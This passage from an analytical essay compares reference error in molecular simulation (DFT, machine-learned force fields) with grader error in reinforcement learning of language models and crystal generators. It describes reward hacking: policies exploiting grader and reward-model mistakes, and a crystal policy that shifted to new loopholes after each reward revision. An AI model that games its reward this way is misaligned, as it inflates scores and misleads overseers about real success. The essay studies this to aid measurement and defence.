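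Audit labels used to guide training can no longer serve as a second reference, because the policy can learn to exploit their mistakes just as it exploits the original grader's. The team still needs a separate check, kept out of training, to measure T.

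## Where the comparison with force fields holds and where it fails

A close match to a reference doesn't show how accurate the reference is. The error formula for the feldspar network includes no measured quantity, and fitting error under a grader doesn't include the intended score, so either error can be zero even when the reference is wrong.

Better fitting also cannot be relied on to remove the reference's error. For machine-learned force fields, Dral and colleagues write that lowering the fitting error alone cannot systematically correct errors in the quantum method behind the training data. An imperfect fit is sometimes closer to experiment than the reference is, but only by chance, as happened with the water network's density. A perfect fit would still have left most of that network's error in the melting point of ice.

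Detecting the reference's error requires outside evidence. For graders, this follows from the limit that Moya and colleagues proved. An audit avoids that limit because each audited answer rules out every definition of correctness that disagrees with its label. Similarly, more SCAN calculations would determine SCAN's melting point for ice more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal the real one. A single measurement of the real melting point is evidence against every functional that predicts a different value.

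Dral and colleagues write about chemistry and Moya and colleagues write about graders, so the parallel between them is an inference. The parallel weakens when we compare how the models learn and how people then use them.

### Two ways to line up the parts

A force field is trained to reproduce DFT values, so an energy that is too low is as wrong as one that is too high by the same amount. A policy writes answers, and its training always favours a higher score from the grader. Treating the policy as the counterpart of the force field therefore compares a model trained to maximise a score with one trained to match reference values.

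A learned reward model is a closer counterpart to a force field, because engineers fit it to preference labels much as chemists fit a network to DFT energies. The policy then corresponds to the simulation, which uses the fitted function to determine its next step.

| In molecular simulation | If the policy is the force field | If the policy is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | The designers' intentions | The designers' intentions |
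| DFT | The grader | The preference labels |
| Force field | The policy | The learned reward model |
| Simulation run on the force field | The policy in use | The policy in training |

The table is also an inference, but the formulas support its right-hand column. At temperature T, a simulation visits a configuration with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the configuration's energy. This has the same form as the factor exp(r(y)/β) in the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty, with the reward r in place of −E and the penalty strength β in place of kT. A simulation visits a configuration too often when its energy is mistakenly low, just as a policy produces an answer too often when its reward is mistakenly high.

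One difference is that temperature is a physical condition, whereas the team chooses β. A simulation of water at 300 K should favour low energies to the degree that temperature sets, but no value of β is correct in that sense.

The experiments with a "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* match the right-hand column closely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation there. That makes sense if the policies were exploiting the reward models' errors in fitting the gold model, since a better fit leaves fewer errors to exploit. But the gold model stood in for people, so these experiments could not measure how far it departed from real human preferences.

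### Which errors optimisation finds

Simulations drift towards configurations where a force field fits badly. In *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials*, Tzivrailis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 950 DFT configurations of ethanol, a nine-atom molecule. Its average energy error on 1,000 unseen configurations was only 0.01 kcal/mol. The team then ran 32 simulations of a million steps each. The simulations left the realistic shapes and settled into configurations with some atoms stretched far apart and others pushed too close together. The network assigned these configurations energies up to about 10 kcal/mol below the lowest in the DFT data. At the simulation temperature, a drop of 10 kcal/mol makes a configuration about 2,200 times as probable.

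Training constrains the network's energies only near the training data. Elsewhere they can be too high or too low, and a simulation moves toward configurations where they are too low. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials for materials science* (Mishin, 2021) describes machine-learned force fields as accurate to about 1 meV per atom within the range of their data but poor outside it. Traditional force fields, which have 10 to 20 adjustable parameters and a form based on the physics of bonding, are less accurate but usually stay physically sensible in unfamiliar configurations.

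Tzivrailis and colleagues didn't calculate DFT energies for the distorted molecules, so the exact size of the network's error there is unknown. The impossible bond lengths are good evidence that the low energies were false. The barrier to rotating one end of the molecule is also good evidence, since it came out at about 2.2 kcal/mol instead of the 3.1 in the DFT data.

To repair the network, they continued training it with an extra term:

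loss = fitting error + λ × (average energy of training configurations − average energy of simulated configurations)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Reducing the extra term lowers the energies of the training configurations and raises those of the configurations that simulations drift into. After the correction, all 32 simulations stayed among realistic shapes, and the barrier was close to the DFT value but slightly too high. The average energy error rose only to 0.03 kcal/mol. The correction needed no new DFT calculations, but making the energies accurate far from the training data would still require them.

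It did need a set of configurations from the distribution that the simulation was supposed to reproduce. A team training a policy against a grader usually has no equivalent, because the accepted answers may include the false positives the team wants to remove.

When a policy is trained against unit tests or a prompted judge, the grader is the reference itself rather than a function fitted to it, so optimisation acts directly on the reference's errors. The same thing happens in chemistry when chemists optimise on DFT itself, as they sometimes do, and find DFT's false minima. It differs from a simulation that uses a force field, which may fall into the force field's false minima without ever reaching DFT's.

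*Validation of molecular crystal structures from powder diffraction data* reports that when DFT moved the atoms of measured crystals to lower the energy, a proton jumped to a new position in two families of crystals. Neutron diffraction had already located these atoms, so the calculated positions were wrong. The jump probably happened because the PBE functional makes hydrogen bonds too strong.

A search through many structures gives such errors more chances to matter. Beran, Sugden and colleagues (2021), in *How many more polymorphs of ROY remain undiscovered*, studied ROY, a molecule named for its red, orange and yellow crystals, which has 12 fully characterised crystal forms. They generated candidate structures with a model that needed less computation than DFT, then used DFT to refine and rank about 300 of them. DFT ranked 92 structures as more stable than the yellow form that experiments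 show to be the most stable, and nobody has observed the structure it ranked first. In 96% of those 92, the molecules had the shapes associated with red and orange crystals.

The cause is *delocalisation error*, a tendency of common functionals to spread electrons out too much, which makes flatter molecules seem more stable than they are. This resembles an exploitable error in a grader because one recognisable feature gives an undeserved advantage wherever it appears.

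So optimisation can reach the reference's own errors in chemistry as well. But a policy that finds a flaw in a grader on one task can use it on the next, whereas a conventional structure search starts again with each molecule. Most learning systems also avoid DFT because it takes too much computation. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) describes DFT as the most reliable reward but too demanding for reinforcement learning, and uses a machine-learned force field instead.

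Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) combined the two fields in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They used GRPO to train a policy that proposes crystals, including which elements they contain. A machine-learned force field supplied the energies for the reward. The stability part of the reward compared a crystal's energy with the *hull*, the lowest energy that known competing materials can reach at the same composition. Other parts favoured new and varied structures.

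The team revised the reward several times as the policy found ways to exploit it:

1. With no limit on the stability reward, the policy moved to lithium–oxygen compositions that the force field wrongly placed far below the hull.
2. After the team capped the reward, the policy moved to compositions with few known competitors, where almost anything looks stable.
3. The team then excluded such crystals from the training update, so they earned neither reward nor punishment. The policy began to produce single elements in unfamiliar packings. These made up 53.5% of the structures that a standard benchmark counted as near-stable, unique and new.
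4. A penalty for single elements reduced that share to 0.4%. With the full reward, 45.5% of the policy's proposals met the benchmark's criteria, compared with 13.4% before reinforcement learning.

The lithium–oxygen crystals scored well because of errors in the fitted energies, helped by a shortage of known competitors. The later exploits would have worked even with perfect energies. DFT, which was never part of the reward, confirmed 63 of the 67 stability claims checked at compositions with enough known competitors. Another 21 crystals were at compositions with too few. DFT agreed with the force field's energies for these, but could not settle whether they were stable because the DFT hull lacked the same competitors.

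### Measurements and intentions

Experiments sometimes disagree, as they do for diffusion in liquid copper, but they try to measure a quantity that exists whether or not anyone has measured it, so researchers can estimate it in several ways. For example, the ethanol data came from a simulation nominally at 500 K, but Tzivrailis and colleagues found that the molecule was much hotter. The simulation's temperature control had probably supplied enough energy for all 27 degrees of freedom of the nine atoms, although only the 21 internal ones carried it. That would give a temperature of 500 × 27/21 = 643 K. Estimates from the atoms' speeds and from fluctuations in energy gave 649 K and 667 K.

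Designers may not have settled on what they want before the outputs exist. In a 2024 study, people needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Several added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. *Who Validates the Validators?*, which reports the study, calls this *criteria drift*.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) makes such revision part of training by adding criteria as new weaknesses appear. One added criterion penalises needless detail and long lists. It might have reduced the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed in medical answers, which the original rubrics did little to discourage.

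When designers revise their criteria, reference error can change even if the policy and the grader stay the same. Suppose 60 of 100 answers meet the original criteria, but the designers then notice padding and decide that 15 of those 60 are unacceptable. True success falls from 60% to 45%, so reference error, G − T, rises by 15 points. To compare the start and end of training fairly, the team has to grade both sets of answers by the same version of the criteria.

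Chemistry has this problem too when the aim is a useful discovery rather than just a correct prediction. Measurement can't settle whether magnesium in an unfamiliar packing counts as a new material. The benchmark counted it, but Prakash and colleagues did not. So the contrast is more between measuring a property and choosing a goal than between chemistry and AI.

### A ladder for quantum methods but not for judges

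Quantum methods can be roughly ranked by accuracy without relying on how well they agree with one another. Dral and colleagues point to two such rankings. *Jacob's ladder* ranks density functionals, broadly by how much information about the electrons they use. The *Pople diagram* arranges other methods by how fully they treat the interactions between electrons and by basis set size. Moving far enough along both axes leads to the exact solution of the equations, so chemists can extrapolate beyond any calculation they have run, as in the ammonia demonstration.

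The ranking of methods by accuracy is only rough. For seven crystal forms of ROY, DFT's typical error against measured energy differences was 6.1 kJ/mol, while the model used to generate the candidates, which needs less computation, had an error of 2.5 kJ/mol. That model took the energies of the molecule's shapes from a functional with less delocalisation error. *Frontiers of molecular crystal structure prediction for pharmaceuticals and functional organic materials* notes that DFT's bias for this molecule can exceed the whole energy range of the known forms. Still, chemists knew what caused the bias and which kind of method would avoid it.

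AI judges differ in quality as well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five possible training judges with their panel of three other models on medical rubrics. Agreement ranged from 61.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 92.6% for GPT-5. GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.4%, though it has fewer parameters than the Qwen model. Because judges share errors, high agreement with the panel does not by itself show that a judge is accurate.

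AI judges can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model splits a rubric into smaller criteria, and the rubric is edited where a panel of AI judges disagrees most. The edited rubrics increased the judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

When calculations converge as the basis set grows, chemists have a theoretical reason to expect the limit to be right for that treatment of the electrons. The evidence on shared errors suggests that no comparable theory applies to AI judges, so their convergence doesn't imply that they are approaching the designers' intentions. A useful ranking of judges may still exist for a narrow task with known answers.

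### Errors that cancel

An error that is the same for every value cancels reliably because only differences matter. Adding a constant to every energy changes neither the forces on the atoms nor the ranking of crystals. Likewise, if a judge scores every answer 0.2 too low, GRPO subtracts a group average that is also 0.2 too low, and each answer's advantage stays the same.

Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, describe a judge's score as a sum:

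score = true reward + bias(y) + noise

Random noise tends to average out over many answers, and any bias shared by all answers cancels within a group. Bias that varies from answer to answer, such as a bonus for self-praise, remains. In their account, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

DFT's error for ROY follows the same pattern. It largely cancels between crystals whose molecules have the same shape, but not between crystals with flat molecules and crystals with twisted ones. Beran and colleagues therefore recalculated only the energy of each molecule's shape with a more accurate method. The typical error fell from 6.1 to 0.4 kJ/mol, and the yellow form came out as the most stable, as in experiments.

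Other errors cancel by luck. In Dral and colleagues' calculations, the CCSD method gives the right barrier for ammonia because its basis-set error offsets the error in its treatment of the electrons, but its errors are larger over the surrounding configurations. For the drug rotigotine, a calculation put one crystal form 7.6 kJ/mol below another, close to the measured 7.5. The *Frontiers* review suggests that errors may have cancelled there too. A chemist can test for this by checking a second property.

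Training can destroy a cancellation that held at the start. Suppose a judge's bias averages zero over the starting policy's answers, follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and is unrelated to true quality. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, its average over the trained policy's answers becomes

average bias after training = s² / β

If s and β are both 0.1, the judge now overrates the answers by 0.1 on average, and halving β doubles that. By the same calculation, a force field's energies will be too low by s²/kT on average in the configurations that a simulation visits. These results are derived under simple assumptions, not measured in experiments, and real biases may not follow a bell curve. They still explain why an audit that finds no average bias before training offers little reassurance about bias at the end of training.

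### What a fixed reference provides

A fixed density functional or a fixed test suite lets a team repeat a calculation, regrade old outputs and compare two policies on equal terms. If the score changes, the team knows that the change came from the outputs rather than the standard. Known errors also don't change, so a wrong program that once passed can serve as a permanent example when someone repairs the tests.

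Although the verdict on each output stays fixed, the average reference error still changes with the policy, just as DFT's average error depends on which structures a search visits.

Changing the reference during training can close known loopholes, as Prakash and colleagues did with each revision of their reward. But scores from before and after a change measure different things, so comparing them requires a second, fixed reference. DFT was that reference for the crystals. It agreed with 63 of the 67 claims, which is good evidence that the policy was not simply exploiting the force field's errors, but only experiments can show whether those crystals are stable in a laboratory.
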